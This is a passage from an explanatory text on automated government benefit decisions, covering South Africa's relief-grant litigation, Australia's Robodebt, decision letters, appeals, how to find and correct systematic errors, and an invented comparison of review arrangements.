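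### South Africa's relief grant in court

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays 370 rand a month to people with almost no income. Regulations from April 2022 allowed only online applications and often treated the result of an automated check as final. The software searched bank accounts and government databases for income. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that any deposit could count as income, even a loan or money the applicant was holding for somebody else.

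Suppose an unemployed woman lets her neighbour's son send 900 rand to her bank account because the neighbour doesn't have one. The bank record is accurate, but only she can explain whose money it is. Kamolane-Kgadima and Matizirofa (2026), in *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights*, argue that the grant system cannot consider such informal arrangements without human review.

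The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. Gaffley attributes the fall to the new application process, though the totals do not show how many of the people who lost the grant still qualified. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria held several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the bank and database checks. Gaffley notes that the ruling does not make automated decisions unlawful in themselves.

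The government appealed to the Supreme Court of Appeal. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, the National Treasury warned that expanding the grant as the High Court had ordered could cost up to 139 billion rand a year (Damons 2026, in *South Africa*). That estimate is for the wider grant, so it is little guide to the cost of having officers check disputed deposits. The judges asked whether the government's kiosks and other help were enough for people without telephones, internet access or digital skills, and reserved their judgment.

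### Telling people what happened and why

People can challenge an automated decision only if they know about it. Suppose Duarte's agency had refused her allowance without an officer. Its letter could read:

"A computer made this decision. It counted two payments from your employer in July, 900 euros on the 1st and 900 euros on the 31st. Together they are above the limit of 1,500 euros. No officer has read the note on your form. If a payment belongs to another month or is not income, you can tell us by telephone, online or at any office."

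Duarte can see from this letter which fact to dispute. If the agency had written only "your income is too high", she would have had to guess which month and which payments it meant. DHS did not explain in its Robodebt notices how it had calculated the debt, so even people who suspected a mistake had trouble finding it.

The agency also has to make sure the letter arrives. Amato updated her address online ten days after DHS took her tax refund, but DHS did not resend its earlier letters. An agency could delay any penalty or deduction until it has evidence that the person received the notice. The Royal Commission recommended that Services Australia, which succeeded DHS, generally stop recovering a debt while the person disputes it. It also wanted agencies to explain on their websites how their automated decisions work, and to make the underlying rules available to independent experts.

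### An appeal that looks at the case afresh

An appeal is useful only if the person who hears it can change the decision and is willing to question the method behind it. When Amato telephoned in February 2019, DHS had an officer check her debt. The officer noticed the fortnight for which DHS had paid her nothing and reduced the alleged overpayment from $2,924.28 to $2,504.42. But the officer used the same average for the remaining fortnights, which left almost all of the false debt in place.

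Duarte's appeal should go to an officer who had no part in the refusal. This officer reads her file before seeing the system's output, accepts new evidence, and has the power to grant the allowance and to report a possible fault in the rule.

Duarte may also have to appeal to a tribunal if the agency's own officers must follow the guidance she is disputing. Tribunal members were willing to reject averaging when DHS was not. But their rulings helped few other people because DHS treated each one as a correction to a single file. The Royal Commission recommended that the two departments identify important rulings and bring them to senior officials, and that the tribunal's successor publish them.

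### Finding everyone with the same error

When Duarte wins her appeal, the agency should ask who else has two wages in one month. It can work through the following steps:

1. Stop similar refusals while staff investigate.
2. Describe the fault in terms of the data, such as "two wages from one employer in a calendar month, at least one of them paid early".
3. Search all past decisions for that pattern, including those an officer approved, back to the date when the rule took effect.
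4. Have officers decide a random sample of the matches, and a second sample of refusals outside the pattern, in case the description is too narrow.
5. Correct every affected case and pay what the agency owes without waiting for applications.
6. Reverse whatever followed from the error, including penalties, debts and records that the agency sent elsewhere.
7. Publish the number of people affected and the number the agency has not managed to reach.

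The third step could easily be too narrow. If Duarte's agency searched only its fully automated refusals, it would miss people like Amato, whose debt an officer had approved.

Asking people to apply for a correction is cheaper, but it leaves out those who never hear that they can apply. From at least 2003 to 2020, Australia used another unlawful method, called income apportionment, which spread wages across more than one fortnight, as Legal Aid NSW's *Statement on calculating social security debts* (2026) explains. It may have affected up to three million people, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *High Court decision provides important clarity for up to three million people* (2026). The government offers up to 600 dollars for each eligible debt, but people have to apply, and a payment does not cancel the debt.

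Recalculating millions of old debts individually would take years and might leave some people owing more, so a flat payment is a defensible compromise. The agency could still write to everyone it can identify and pay them unless they object. The government has taken a simpler approach to small accidental debts. According to Gallagher and Plibersek, in *Delivering a fairer, more efficient social security system*, it raised the waiver limit to 250 dollars and expected about 1.2 million debts to be waived or never arise in 2025–26.

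### Why few appeals do not mean few errors

Only 1.1% of Robodebt debts went through a formal internal review, as Browne and Brumby-Rendell report from government figures. Even if every review had succeeded, DHS would have learned of only 11 wrong debts in every 1,000, yet every debt that rested only on averaging was invalid. Many review officers also used averaging, so DHS could have pointed to both a low appeal rate and a low success rate as evidence that the scheme worked.

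People had many reasons not to ask for a review. Some never received the letter, and others assumed that the government's records were better than their own memory. When people complained, staff often told them that DHS would not reconsider the debt without payslips or bank statements, or steered them towards an informal reassessment. For someone in casual work, paying a wrong debt of 200 dollars may be cheaper than losing two days' wages to look for evidence.

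A low success rate for appeals can also mislead, because an appeal that mostly repeats the automated check will reach the same result whether or not the first decision was right. According to *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026), the organisations that brought the South African case told the appeal court that database checks had a 33% rate of wrongful exclusion and that 99% of appeals failed. These figures come from one side of the case.

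In the invented caseload, the system gets the claims of 800 people with irregular earnings wrong each month. If all these errors are refusals and nobody notices for six months, the system wrongly refuses 4,800 people. If 2% of them appeal and every appeal succeeds, the agency pays 96 people and still owes the allowance to 4,704. It would find the rest only by searching for the fault behind the successful appeals.

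### What automation can do for the public

In the Australian and Michigan failures, governments took money from people on weak evidence. Automation can do much more good when a government already has the facts it needs to give people something. Dutch taxpayers whose returns raise no questions do not have to wait for an official to read them, and research on agencies like the Dutch student-grant office found that expert systems made decisions more legally sound. The Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 5* lists efficiency, accuracy and consistency among the potential benefits, though this is not evidence that a particular system delivers them.

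Michigan's clearing of criminal records is a good example from a different field. The state allowed some people with old convictions to have their records cleared, but they had to apply to a court. J. J. Prescott and Sonja Starr found in a 2020 study that only 6.5% of eligible people had succeeded within five years of qualifying. The procedure was slow and complicated, and many people did not know about it. Since April 2023 the state has cleared many eligible convictions automatically. Software can apply a fixed waiting period to every record, including those of people who would never have applied.

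Requiring people to apply for help also affects equality, because it favours those who have time, good advice and confidence with officials. Most eligible people can still go without help even when a careful officer decides every application fairly. Automatic grants can reach them if the records are accurate.

### Open automation compared with nominal review

Automatic refusals are harder to justify but, as in the heating office, they may still serve people better than a three-minute review. One reason is that people may be more likely to object when they know that nobody has considered their circumstances. Suppose a system produces 1,000 wrong refusals, and everyone who objects wins. The percentages below are invented.

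| Arrangement | Corrected before the letter | Corrected after an objection | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-minute review, where 10% of errors are caught and 5% of the remaining people object | 100 | 45 | 855 |
| Open automation with a clear letter and telephone appeals, where 30% object | 0 | 300 | 700 |
| Full review with the same letter and appeals, where 70% of errors are caught and 30% of the remaining people object | 700 | 90 | 210 |

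In this example, open automation does better than the three-minute review if more than 14.5% of wrongly refused people object. It also frees the officers who were approving outputs to answer calls and hear appeals. But 700 people still go without the money, and those who object have to wait for it. Full review leaves far fewer people in that position, so it remains the better choice for refusals if the agency can staff it.

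The 30% is also an average. Perhaps half of the people who read the language well and have a telephone would object, but only one in twenty of those who are homeless or seriously ill might do so. The agency can check this by deciding a random sample of refusals again and comparing what share of wrongly refused people in each group had objected. If few people in a group had objected, officers need to contact people in that group before a refusal takes effect, because a right of appeal will not help them in time.
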